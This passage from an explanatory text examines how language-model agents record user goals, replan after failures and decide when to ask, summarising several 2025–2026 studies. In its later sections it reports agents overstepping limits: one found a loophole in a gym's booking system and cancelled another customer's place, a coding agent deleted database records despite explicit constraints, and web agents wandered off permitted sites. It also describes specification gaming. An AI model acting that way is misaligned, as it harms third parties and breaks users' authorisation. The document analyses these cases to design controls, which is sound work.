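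Fikes and colleagues show the benefit of keeping the two separate. A robot has to close a window, and its plan is to push a particular box to the window and climb on it. When it gets there, it finds another box already under the window. PLANEX identifies this box as a substitute, so the robot climbs on it instead. If the task had been to get the first box under the window, the second box would have been in the way.

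Their system also contains a small version of the error. In another example, the task is to have any box in a certain room. When PLANEX prepares the plan, it fixes the box as the one STRIPS happened to choose, because the proof of the goal relied on that object being a box. Its completion test then checks for that specific box, so another box in the room wouldn't satisfy it. Fikes and colleagues knew how to make the test more general but avoided the extra complication.

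An assistant can avoid this by recording its bookings in the execution state, with a note of what each one is for and what it costs to undo:

```
hotel:       booked, 10 to 13 May, €300
serves:      hotel within walking distance of the venue
cancelling:  €50 fee, rest refunded
```

When the flight sells out, the assistant can use the second line to check what any replacement must provide and the third to calculate whether a change is worthwhile.

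The opposite mistake is to record an end as a means. If Ana had asked for her original hotel because she was meeting a colleague there for breakfast, the record should contain the breakfast, with its time and place. The assistant could then move her to a nearby hotel and still get her to the meeting. If the record listed the hotel only as a booking near the venue, the assistant could move her to a hotel on the other side of the venue, too far away to reach breakfast on time.

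## How well language-model agents replan

After Ana's flight sells out, her assistant has to notice the failure, find another plan for getting her to Lisbon, and carry it out. If there is no other plan, it has to stop and tell her. Recent tests cover each of these steps, and language-model agents do much better on some than on others.

### When agents reconsider

Most agents follow the pattern of ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and starts again. It has no separate plan to repair, so if an airline's site rejects a purchase, the model reads the error message as it would any other result and reasons about what to do next.

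ADaPT, also from 2023, makes a plan only where the agent needs one. An executor attempts a sub-task. If it reports failure, a planner splits the sub-task into smaller ones, and the executor attempts each of those in the same way, up to a set depth. "Buy the flight" might become "search for flights on 10 May", "pick one that fits" and "pay for it". Splitting works well when a sub-task is too big for the executor. If the flight is sold out, splitting helps only if the smaller steps include a new search. If the executor doesn't detect that it has failed, the planner isn't called.

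Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, has a lead agent that directs several others and keeps two ledgers. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, guesses and the plan. The lead agent uses the progress ledger to record at each step whether the task is complete, whether the agents are repeating themselves and which agent should act next. After too many steps without progress, it revises the task ledger and writes a new plan. The two ledgers resemble Ana's goal record and execution state, except that the task ledger mixes the plan with the facts.

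Some later systems, such as Plan-and-Act (2025), write a plan for the whole task and repair it when something goes wrong. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared this approach with ReAct's in two simulated worlds that the agent could only partly see. In one, it had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. In the other, it had to find a household object and move it to another room. A cautious agent planned only as far as its observations allowed, while a bold one filled the gaps with assumptions and planned all the way to the goal.

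Bold and cautious agents solved about the same share of problems, but the bold agents usually had many more failed attempts. In the coin task, the researchers sometimes supplied accurate statistics, for example that one room lay west of another 83 per cent of the time. Bold agents then needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model than cautious ones, but they saved few calls without the statistics. The models also treated the more likely connections almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

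Huang and colleagues recommend that agents act boldly when failures are easy to undo and cautiously otherwise. Ana's assistant could therefore assume that seats are available while it compares trips, but not when it cancels her hotel. The experiment measures how far ahead agents commit, so it doesn't show whether they abandon good plans too soon or keep bad ones too long.

### Noticing the failure

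In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks that require a chain of simulated tools, in areas such as travel, shopping and finance. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which were either open or silent and either temporary or permanent. An open fault returns an error message, such as "Too Many Requests" or "Tool Not Found". A silent fault returns a reply in a usable format but with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. If the fault is temporary, a second call works.

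By their definition, an agent recovers from a fault if it retries successfully after a temporary fault, switches to an alternative that works, or stops when there is no alternative. The table shows the percentage of faults from which agents recovered when their prompt warned them about faults. It gives results for five of the models and an average.

| Model | Open, temporary | Open, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
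|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57.7 | 27.8 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.0 | 33.6 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.4 | 47.9 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6 | 38.9 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 29.4 |
| Average of all nine | 81.4 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 17.6 |

The remedy for a temporary fault, whether open or silent, is simply to call the tool again. The fall from 81.4 to 27.7 per cent therefore shows roughly how much agents lose when they have to detect the fault themselves. Agents can also fail after detecting a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognised that the data was corrupt and called the next tool anyway.

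Averaged over temporary and permanent faults, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the fault was silent. The gap could be wider in practice, because the researchers had a model generate wrong replies that would be obvious to a human or an AI, with physical impossibilities, contradictions or missing fields. If a booking site showed Ana's assistant a fare of €640 instead of the correct €690, nothing would look wrong.

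The warning made a large difference. It said that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and told the agent to consider whether each reply was complete and reasonable and to stop and explain if no approach worked. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 5.1 per cent of silent temporary faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 8.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 12.4 per cent.

The warning also helped with open errors. Claude completed 77.0 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong. With a temporary open error, it completed 49.0 per cent under the standard prompt and 75.5 per cent with the warning. The model could evidently handle such errors, but often didn't unless it was warned that they might occur. A developer can add a warning like this with almost no effort.

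Larger models recover better, but recovery improves more slowly with size than fault-free success does. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in fault-free success and 4.9 points in recovery. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only six models, from four developers, and they differ in training as well as size.

An agent can also avoid some failures by checking the situation before it acts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this. It gives agents 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and keeps a formal version of each task hidden from them. The formal version determines whether each action is possible when the agent attempts it, whether the goal is met at the end, and whether any plan could meet it.

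When the model wrote out a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. No agent solved more than 40 per cent when acting step by step, even though it could check the current state at any time. The agents themselves caused this drop, because they could always have fetched the full description, written the same plan and carried it out. They also had enough calls to check the state before every action of the shortest plan.

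Agents mostly acted without checking first, and most of their failed attempts ended with an action that wasn't possible at the time. Adding a memory of past mistakes or a second model as critic didn't improve on plain ReAct. The test is stricter than most booking sites because one impossible action ends the attempt, so it measures how careful agents are before acting but not how well they recover from mistakes. Success varied more between the four models than between prompts or agent designs. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old, so current models may do considerably better.

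### Finding another way

In the tool experiment, average recovery from open faults fell from 81.4 per cent to 38.1 per cent when the fault was permanent. The agent received an error message in both cases, so most of the fall reflects trouble choosing what to do next.

The difficulty depends on how much of the plan has to change. When another tool could directly replace the broken one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70 per cent of tasks with a permanent open fault, compared with 78 per cent when nothing failed. When the alternative was a different sequence of several tools, it completed 35 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without a fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern, with 75 per cent for a direct replacement and 41 per cent for a different sequence. (All these figures are with the warning.)

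Buying Ana another flight is a direct replacement. Plan C from the previous section moves her to a cheaper hotel to help pay for a more expensive flight, so the agent has to change several steps together. These results suggest that an assistant would find the first kind of repair much more reliably than the second.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied replanning on live websites, using 104 tasks such as finding a shop's opening hours. They separated the work into three parts: a model writes a plan as a list of sub-tasks, tries to carry out each one by clicking and typing, and makes a new plan if a sub-task keeps failing. They mainly used GPT-5-nano, but also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are small models from 2025.

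They compared plans in plain English with plans in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems that gives each action preconditions and effects. A PDDL-style plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt has three lines:

```
(search "red t-shirt")
(filter_by_price "low")
(select_top_result)
```

Plans in English tended to be longer than plans in PDDL and to include details about pages the model hadn't seen yet. With GPT-5-nano, English plans averaged 5.5 sub-tasks, compared with 4.4 for PDDL plans and 3.0 for plans written by people. In the English plans, 29.4 per cent of the steps matched nothing in the human plan, compared with 15.4 per cent in the PDDL plans. Agents needed an average of 8.9 actions to carry out the PDDL plans and 11.9 for the English ones.

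The benefit seems to come from brevity rather than formal checking. The same model wrote the plan and then defined the plan's actions, and it was told to make the two consistent. A plan that couldn't work on the real site could therefore still pass the check.

When a sub-task failed, the model had to judge whether the old plan could be saved. If so, it continued from the last successful step; otherwise, it discarded the plan and started again. One round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5-nano's results with both formats, but Gemini's improved little. Aghzal and colleagues don't report results for the two choices separately, so their results don't show when continuing is better than starting again. Replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, which may account for some of the gain.

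The revised plans were less like the human ones, but the agent completed more of their sub-tasks, presumably because it had now seen how the site worked. In PDDL plans, the share of human steps that were missing rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Part of this rise may be an artefact, since a model that continued was told to list only the remaining steps. But English plans written under the same instructions showed no such rise.

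Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, tested a more structured procedure on a simulated household robot. The robot receives a dialogue in which one person explains a chore to another, and GPT-4o turns it into a plan. When a step fails, a language model works through up to three questions, and a fourth comes after the plan is finished:

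1. Does the task still need this step? If the robot can't clean a mug because the mug is already clean, it moves on.
2. Is a precondition missing? The robot may need to pick up a knife before it can slice bread.
3. Can something else achieve the same result, such as another knife?
4. If the whole plan is done and the task still isn't, what is missing?

With GPT-4o, this raised success from 24.9 to 36.5 per cent on one set of tasks and from 22.1 to 31.2 per cent on another. A single prompt that gave the model the same information and asked it to reason step by step reached 30.9 and 27.5 per cent.

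Most of the improvement came from the second and fourth questions. Removing either one reduced success on the first set to 32.0 per cent, and removing both reduced it to 26.0 per cent, barely above the result with no recovery. In 63 per cent of the tasks that succeeded only after the final question, the model had added steps or objects that the original plan left out. Much of this recovery therefore consisted of repairing a poor first plan. Asking the final question also requires knowing that the task has failed. The simulator can determine that, but Ana's assistant would have to check its bookings against her record.

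Removing the third question, about alternatives, lowered the score by only about one point. Some of the model's substitutes changed the task instead of achieving it. It proposed apples when it couldn't find lettuce for a salad, and the sofa when it saw no chair to put the remote controls on. Either might suit a real household, but the person had asked for something else. The same kind of substitution could lead an assistant to choose plan B, which gets Ana to Lisbon three hours late, unless code checked the plan against her record.

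### When the plan isn't the problem

Better plans help only if the agent can carry them out. When Aghzal and colleagues gave agents plans that people had prepared, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4 per cent of the web tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3 per cent. For these models, the larger problem was turning a sensible sub-task into the right clicks. One agent had to filter a list by the "Safety department" but instead pressed a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page on the company's safety practices.

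These percentages are approximate because GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers checked 50 of its judgments on whole tasks and agreed with 43.

The household robot had similar trouble. It couldn't find the object it needed in 41.1 per cent of failed steps, and it was standing in the wrong place in another 32.2 per cent. Farag and colleagues also examined 30 steps that still failed after the model had suggested missing preconditions. The suggestion was wrong in only four. The object was missing in 16, and in the other 10 the suggestion was right but the robot couldn't carry it out.

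An agent that can't tell a bad plan from bad execution may replace a good plan. If Ana's assistant presses the wrong button on a booking site and gets no results, it may conclude that there are no flights, give up the hotel near the venue, and look for a different trip.

Agents may also respond to a difficulty by leaving the site they were supposed to use. On the live websites, GPT-5-nano often searched Google or guessed a web address when it got stuck. About 17 per cent of its actions were outside the required site, and 32 per cent of the addresses it tried to open didn't exist. If Ana has allowed only two booking sites, an agent that goes elsewhere breaks one of her rules even if it finds a flight. A program could enforce this rule by blocking other addresses, rather than relying on the model to follow it.

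### Repeating what failed

Outright repetition seems less common than the other failures. Aghzal and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano took the same action more than three times in 10.4 per cent of its failures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 16.7 per cent. A broader measure, the share of all actions that left the page unchanged, was higher, at 34.2 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 41.2 per cent for Gemini.

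In one of their examples, an agent searches for deals at an amusement park. It tries to choose the park from a menu and fails. It clicks on the menu, tries again and fails, then repeats both steps with the same result. Each click succeeds, so the agent seems to be making progress, although the step it needs has failed three times in the same way. A rule against repeating the last action wouldn't stop this loop. The program would have to record which sub-task each action was for and count each sub-task's failures.

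Zhu and colleagues also report that agents get trapped in futile loops, but their main evidence is weaker than it looks. They measure the cost of recovery as

cost = 1 − (*c*\* / *c*) × *success*,

where *c*\* is the smallest number of tool calls that would complete the task after the fault, *c* is the number the agent made, and *success* is 1 or 0. (If the agent made fewer calls than *c*\*, the formula uses *c*\* for both.) An agent that completes the task in twice the necessary calls has a cost of 0.5. But an agent that fails always has a cost of 1, whether it made 20 useless calls or gave up after one. Average costs above 0.7 for silent permanent faults therefore mostly restate that agents failed.

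In the household tests, a task ended after too many failed actions, so repeating a failed step could end it. Asking first whether the step still mattered reduced the share of tasks that ended this way from 8 to 6 per cent. But the models differed widely in how many failed steps they rated as important, from 66 per cent for GPT-4o to 42 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 25 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. This may partly be because GPT-4o had written the plans for all three models and so was rating its own work. A model that skips steps too readily avoids loops but could also skip steps the user needs, such as Ana's flight.

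### Knowing when to stop

Zhu and colleagues included tasks in which a tool fails permanently and has no replacement, so the agent should stop and explain that the task can't be done. With an open error and the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 5 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. The warning raised these figures to 39 and 21 per cent. Even with an explicit instruction to stop, both models usually failed to do so correctly. A typical mistake was to continue to steps that depended on the missing result.

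Agents are also poor at recognising goals that were impossible from the start. Ten of the tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set had no solution, and the systems recognised this in under 10 per cent of attempts. The systems rarely declared a solvable task impossible, but this looks more like a general tendency not to give up than an ability to distinguish solvable tasks from impossible ones.

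For a trip like Ana's, the assistant doesn't need to rely on the model's judgement about whether to keep looking, because code can try every combination of flight and hotel. This doesn't work if the search missed an airline, or for tasks where nobody can list all the options.

### A record or a transcript?

None of these five studies compares replanning from a structured goal with replanning from a transcript. In most of them, the agent has its whole history when it makes a new plan. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, some agents wrote their beliefs in PDDL and an ordinary planning program found the route, but even these agents rebuilt the PDDL from the full history each time. Some of them failed to update which room they were in, so they gave the planner a precise but wrong starting location.

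The household robot comes closest to using a goal record. After a failure, the model receives the name of the task, the plan and a structured description of the scene, but not the original dialogue. Farag and colleagues didn't test a version that reread the dialogue, so their gains show that the recovery procedure helps, but not whether the record does. Their results provide some evidence that details from the conversation matter later. The system stored any object locations mentioned in the dialogue, such as a potato being in the fridge, and used them to search for missing objects. Without this search, success fell from 36.5 to 31.5 per cent.

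The SKILL.state experiment compared a state with a transcript after unannounced changes in a warehouse. The agent made corrections faster with the state, but its job stayed the same throughout. The goals in the five newer studies don't change during a task either, so those studies can't show whether an agent that replans after a failure goes back to a requirement the user has since replaced, as Ana's assistant would if it searched for flights on 11 May.

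A direct test would have the user change one requirement early in a task, then make an action fail much later. The same model would replan from the transcript, from a goal record with an execution state, or from both, with the same tools and number of attempts. The researchers would count how often the new plan met the current requirements, how often it followed the old requirement, and how often the agent changed a requirement itself. They would also need some tasks in which an important detail appears only in the transcript. Otherwise the record would contain everything the agent needed, and the test would favour it.

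## How a recorded goal departs from what the user wants

An assistant can check every booking against Ana's record, replan without a mistake, and still arrange a trip she dislikes. This can happen because the record contains something she never said, or because it matches her words but not what she wanted.

### What Ana said, meant and would accept

Ana's messages contain what she said. She meant the trip she had in mind when she wrote them, including details that seemed too obvious to mention. Whether she would accept a particular trip depends on how she would judge it if she saw it, and she may not know that in advance. The assistant has direct access only to the messages.

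A plan can pass every check and still be unacceptable to Ana. After the flight sold out, the only plan that met her whole record cost exactly €900, because it moved her to a cheaper hotel to help pay for a more expensive flight. Her original trip would have cost €720. Perhaps she set €900 as a limit but expected to spend much less, and would be annoyed if the assistant spent all of it. She might like the first hotel enough to go €40 over the limit, or be happy to land at 21:00 and save €150. The check misses all of this because it tests only whether the plan meets each line of the record.

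The same gap creates a legal problem when agents buy things. Mondaq's *The Authority Problem* describes how companies turn a user's instructions into spending thresholds, lists of merchants and machine-readable permissions. Even when an agent stays within all of these, it can be unclear whether the user authorised this purchase "or only something in the neighborhood of it". A dispute would then be about the specific item or price the agent chose, or about a substitute such as Ana's cheaper hotel.

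### Where the errors come from

The simplest error is a misread value, such as a correct time recorded for the wrong event. Suppose Ana has to be at the venue by 18:00, and the assistant stores this as the latest landing time. A flight that lands at 17:45 meets that limit, but she reaches the venue an hour late.

A value can also be out of date. If the record still contains 11 May after Ana's second message, the assistant has missed an explicit change. Unstated changes are harder to notice. Ana set her €900 limit when she planned to stay two nights, from 11 to 13 May. Moving her arrival to 10 May added a third night, at €100, but she didn't mention the budget again. She may want to keep the limit, or she may not have noticed that the extra night uses up part of it. If she would have raised it to €1,000, the assistant could have kept her hotel and bought the €640 flight, for a total of €940.

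A recorded goal can leave out some of what the user wants because the user didn't state it. For example, the hotel at €70 a night might have shared bathrooms. Ana didn't rule those out because it didn't occur to her that a hotel near a conference centre would have them.

The format creates false precision by requiring details the user didn't give. Suppose Ana's first message asks for a flight "getting in around six on the 11th". The arrival field takes a time, so the assistant stores 18:00, and because the program needs a rule for comparing flights, it treats 18:00 as the latest acceptable time. It then rejects a flight that lands at 18:10, which she would have taken, and accepts one that lands at 07:00, which would leave her with most of a day to fill.

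Finally, a measure can replace the aim it was supposed to track. Ana wants to attend the conference, but her completion condition checks only for confirmed bookings. If the organisers postpone the conference by a week, the bookings still satisfy every line, and the assistant reports success.

The damage is greater when an assistant optimizes a measure as far as it can. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to save its user money on a phone plan and cancels the plan. If Ana asked for a trip that wasn't too expensive and the assistant recorded this as a request for the lowest possible price, she could end up with a flight at four in the morning and a bed in a dormitory.

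### Corrections to the MultiWOZ labels

People also make mistakes when they record goals, even when they have a fixed list of slots and can read the whole conversation. The best evidence comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about services in Cambridge. For *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), crowd workers relabelled the dialogue states from the original messages. They changed more than 32 per cent of the state annotations, across 40 per cent of the turns.

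*Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021) lists the main types of error that this revision identified. In Ana's conversation, they would look like this:

- *Delayed value.* The annotator enters 10 May one or more turns after she gives it.
- *Multiple annotation.* The annotator enters 10 May as both the arrival date and the return date.
- *Wrong slot.* The annotator enters 10 May as the return date and leaves the arrival date alone.
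- *Typo.* The annotator misspells the name of her hotel.
- *Forgotten value.* The annotator never enters the €900.

The labels still needed correcting after the first revision. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020), the second revision, changed the state for 17.3 per cent of user messages, affecting 28.2 per cent of the conversations. Just over 12 per cent of the changed states needed corrections to two or more slots.

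*MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) attributes the inconsistencies to annotators interpreting the conversations differently, and notes that this can happen even when they try to apply the same rules. Clearer instructions would therefore remove only some of the errors.

These figures overstate how often people get goals wrong. Most of the changes in version 2.2 dealt with values that users had expressed in more than one way, such as "18:00" and "6 pm", by listing every form. An annotator who had chosen one of those forms hadn't misunderstood the user. A single forgotten value can also make every later state in the same conversation wrong, which inflates the count.

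In another respect, the figures understate the problem for an assistant like Ana's. The annotators only had to record what users had said, and a second team could correct their labels by reading the same messages. The users were following goals that the researchers had assigned, so they had few wishes of their own to leave unstated. The corrections are therefore good evidence that misread, misplaced and outdated values are common, but they don't show how often an accurate label misses what the user meant.

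### A stated goal as evidence

If Ana's words are only a partial guide to what she wants, an assistant could treat each line of her record as evidence about her wishes instead of as the wishes themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for agents that maximise a reward function, a numerical score that a designer writes to describe good behaviour. The designer usually makes sure that the score leads to the right behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In a situation they didn't consider, such as a new type of terrain, the same score may favour something they never wanted.

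The researchers' proposal is to interpret the score in the context in which the designer wrote it. Let *r*\* be the true objective, *r*′ the stated one, and *M* the situation the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*r*\* | *r*′, *M*) ∝ *P*(*r*′ | *r*\*, *M*) × *P*(*r*\*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how probable the objective seemed before the designer stated anything. The middle term is how likely the designer was to write *r*′ if *r*\* was the true objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the central assumption about that term: designers tend to choose an *r*′ that produces good results, judged by *r*\*, in the situation *M*.

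The assistant therefore can't tell from the statement which of two objectives the user has if the statement serves both equally well in *M*. Suppose Ana wrote "by 18:00 on 11 May". She may dislike arriving late on any day, or she may have a dinner that evening. She would need the same flights on 11 May for either reason, so she is about equally likely to write this in either case. An assistant that considered the reasons equally probable before reading her sentence should still do so afterwards.

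This doubt is harmless as long as she travels on the 11th. If she moves her arrival to the 10th, the two reasons lead to different choices, because a flight that lands at 21:00 is unacceptable for the first and fine for the second. Her sentence is therefore a much less reliable guide to what she wants outside the situation she wrote it for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the resulting probabilities to plan cautiously in new situations. For Ana, the cautious choice is the €900 plan, whose flight lands at 16:00 and suits either reason. Keeping her hotel and taking the 21:00 flight would cost €750. Let *p* be the probability that Ana dislikes late arrivals, and suppose that, if she does, a late arrival would bother her as much as losing €400. The later flight then has an expected cost of €750 + €400 × *p*, compared with a certain €900 for the earlier one. The later flight is better on average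 only if *p* is below 150/400, or 37.5 per cent, and a cautious assistant would choose it only if *p* were lower still.

The experiments in the 2017 paper suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Applying it to a conversation is harder, because the calculation requires a list of the things Ana might have written instead and a description of the situation she was thinking about. It also assumes that she chose her words almost as well as possible for that situation, which is more plausible for an engineer who has tested a reward function than for someone typing a quick message. The method does suit Ana's case in one way, because the true objective doesn't have to be expressible in the same terms as the stated one. Her real reason could be a dinner, even though her record has no field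 for dinners.

Treating every line as evidence also creates a risk. An assistant could reason that Ana set €900 for two nights, so she probably means €1,000 for three, and spend the extra €100. To prevent this, the assistant could use its doubts as a reason to be more careful, but never as permission to break a recorded constraint. If *p* were only 10 per cent, it would have good reason to ask Ana about the 18:00 limit, but it still shouldn't book the 21:00 flight on its own.

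### Limits on means

An assistant can also end up outside the situation its user had in mind by finding a method the user never thought of. The best-known case is an Australian man's attempt to get into a Pilates class that was often full. It happened in April 2026, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which cites the BBC. He was using OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the inbox case, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, refers to an ABC News report of 10 August.

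Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that a man asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. It replied that it had found a way around the gym's limit on advance bookings and had booked them months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tried this on the first person in the queue, which moved the man from fourth place to third. When he told it to undo the cancellation, it couldn't. He then had it write a security report and warn the gym.

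The details come mainly from the man's own account and the messages he quoted from his agent, and he has since deleted his blog post about it. If Information Age has the order of events right, the agent also treated a question about whether something was possible as an instruction to do it.

As a goal record, his first request might have been:

```
goal:       a place in the Pilates class
done when:  the gym confirms the booking
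```

The early bookings satisfy both lines. The Directorate classifies the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who spoke to Anadolu about the case, gave an example close to Ana's: "The flight's full and the AI hacks the database to get you in." Her record wouldn't rule that out, because the airline would confirm the booking, the price could be €420, and she would land on time.

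Ana could add a line against breaking into airlines, but she can't list everything she wouldn't want. EHO Musings, a newsletter, compares an agent with a person sent to buy coffee. Nobody has to tell that person not to spend $200, order from a stand 20 miles away or buy a plantation in Hawaii. But that person also doesn't get the passwords, bank details and unrestricted network access that people give to agents. The newsletter proposes giving the agent less access instead of longer instructions.

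For Ana, that could mean a payment card with a €900 limit and logins for two booking sites. These limits would stop some methods, but probably not the one in the gym case. The agent there seems to have needed only an ordinary customer's access, because the system didn't check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A broad constraint, such as "change only Ana's own bookings", would cover that case. The developer could write it once and apply it to every user, so Ana wouldn't have to think of it.

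*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse in a case like this. In a task-lineage failure, the agent keeps a legitimate goal, but its workaround turns the task into one the user never authorised. In a scope-identification failure, the agent misjudges what the authorised task covers. If Ana's assistant responded to a sold-out flight by looking for a weakness in the airline's website, buying a ticket would have turned into attacking a computer system. If it instead cancelled a colleague's reservation because both bookings appeared in the same company account, it would have misjudged which bookings it was allowed to change.

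Soto argues that the two failures need different controls. A clearer list of Ana's own bookings would help with the second failure but not the first. Soto proposes that a system outside the agent reauthorise the work at each material change to the task. The agent would then need permission before moving from joining a waiting list to cancelling a stranger's place on it.

That requires the outside system to recognise the change. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) points out that a harmful result can come from many operations that each look reasonable. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, while most permission systems approve single commands, so a log could show 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. A check for material changes would have to look at the sequence of operations as well as the next step.

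An agent may violate a limit even when the user has written it down. Huang recounts a case in which an investor put key constraints in capital letters, and on the ninth day Replit's coding agent deleted 1,206 records from his database.

### Does it help that people can inspect a record?

One argument for goal records is that they are more faithful because people can inspect them. When a model works from the transcript, nobody sees which arrival date it has inferred until it searches or pays. A record puts the date on one line, where Ana can correct it and code can compare it with the booking.

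How much inspection helps depends on the error.

| Error in Ana's record | Can she find it by reading the record? | Can someone else find it by comparing the record with her messages? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May after she moved to the 10th | Yes | Yes |
| "Around six" stored as a limit of 18:00 | Only if she notices that it has become a strict limit | Yes |
| A €900 limit set for two nights and applied to three | Unlikely, because it is the figure she gave | They can see the reason for doubt, but not the answer |
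| No line about shared bathrooms | Only if the gap occurs to her | No |
| Confirmed bookings used as the test of attending | Only if she thinks of a case where the two differ | Perhaps, because her messages mention the conference |

Inspection works well for the kinds of error that annotators corrected in MultiWOZ but badly for omissions, because an omitted item has no line to inspect.

A wrong record looks authoritative once the user's original words are gone. If Ana wrote "around six" and the entry is "by 18:00", nothing in the entry shows that her time was approximate. Code enforces it as strictly as a real deadline, and the model receives it as an established fact at every later step.

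Daniels, in *Engineering Beyond Agile*, describes the same process in companies. A purpose such as "help customers make a good decision" becomes "maximise conversion" (the share of visitors who buy). Once the new version is part of a workflow or policy, it has authority and stays in effect without anyone approving it again. People who join later may never see the original purpose.

This objection is really about throwing the words away, so the natural reply is to keep them. Each field can have a quotation beside it:

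```
arrive:      10 May, by 18:00
    date:    "make it the 10th instead" (second message)
    time:    "getting in around six on the 11th" (first message)
total cost:  at most €900
    source:  "€900 at the very most" (first message)
```

Anyone who reads the arrival entry can now see that the assistant added the strict limit, and that the hour and the date come from different messages. The quotation for the budget confirms that Ana meant the €900 as a firm limit when she wrote it. Quotations also expose lines that the assistant added. If it had recorded "stay at the hotel booked for €300" as a constraint, it would have had no words of Ana's to quote beside it. A program can check that each quotation appears in her messages, but not that the words support the recorded value.

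The MultiWOZ revisions support this reply, because the workers who corrected the labels relied on the original messages. They couldn't have known from a list of slots and values alone that a date was in the wrong slot or a price was missing.

However, keeping the quotation about arriving "around six on the 11th" puts the old date back into the model's input, and outdated values can influence a model long after the user has replaced them. It would be safer to store the quotations and show them only when they matter. Ordinary checks could use the field alone, and the assistant could bring up the quotation when the 18:00 limit is about to rule out the trip that costs €150 less. Stored quotations wouldn't help with the shared bathroom, because Ana never wrote anything about it.

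## Asking, showing and inferring to correct the record

When Ana's messages don't make clear what she wants, the assistant needs more evidence from her. It can ask a question, show her the record so that she can correct it, or infer what she wants from what she says and does.

### What a question is worth

A question is useful only if some answer would change what the assistant does. Its value is the expected loss it avoids, and the assistant should ask if this value outweighs the disruption to the user.

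Suppose the assistant is unsure whether the 18:00 limit still applies on 10 May, but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it does. It can book a €900 trip that lands at 16:00 or a €750 trip that lands at 21:00. If the limit no longer applies, the earlier trip wastes €150. If it still applies, the later trip leaves Ana €200 worse off, even after the €150 saving. Interrupting her to ask would be as bad for her as losing €10.

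| Choice | Loss if 18:00 is firm (70%) | Loss if 18:00 is soft (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the €900 trip | €0 | €150 | €45 |
| Book the €750 trip | €200 | €0 | €140 |
| Ask, then book | €10 | €10 | €10 |

The best guess loses €45 on average, so asking saves a net €35. If the assistant were more than about 93 per cent sure that the limit was firm, choosing the earlier flight would lose less on average than the €10 cost of asking, and asking wouldn't be worthwhile.

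By the same arithmetic, booking the later flight without asking is better if the chance that the limit is firm is below 5 per cent. But the assistant has to follow the recorded limit until Ana changes it, so strong doubt about the limit makes asking her more valuable.

The table assumes Ana's answer is always right. If she answered hastily and was wrong one time in ten, asking her would avoid an average loss of €26.50 instead of €45, which is still more than asking costs.

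Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let *b* be the assistant's probabilities for what the user wants, and *V*(*b*) the expected benefit of the best action it could take on that basis. The net value of a question *q* is

Σ *P*(*y* | *q*, *b*) × *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*) − *c*,

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, *b*ᵧ is the assistant's revised set of probabilities after answer *y*, and *c* is the cost of asking. In their system, a language model estimates the probabilities, suggests a few questions and predicts the answers. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

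The usual alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, doesn't account for what is at stake. Being 70 per cent sure may be enough for choosing a seat, but it isn't enough when a mistake costs €150. The assistant also has no reason to ask which airline Ana prefers if only one flight fits her record, even if it has no idea of her preference.

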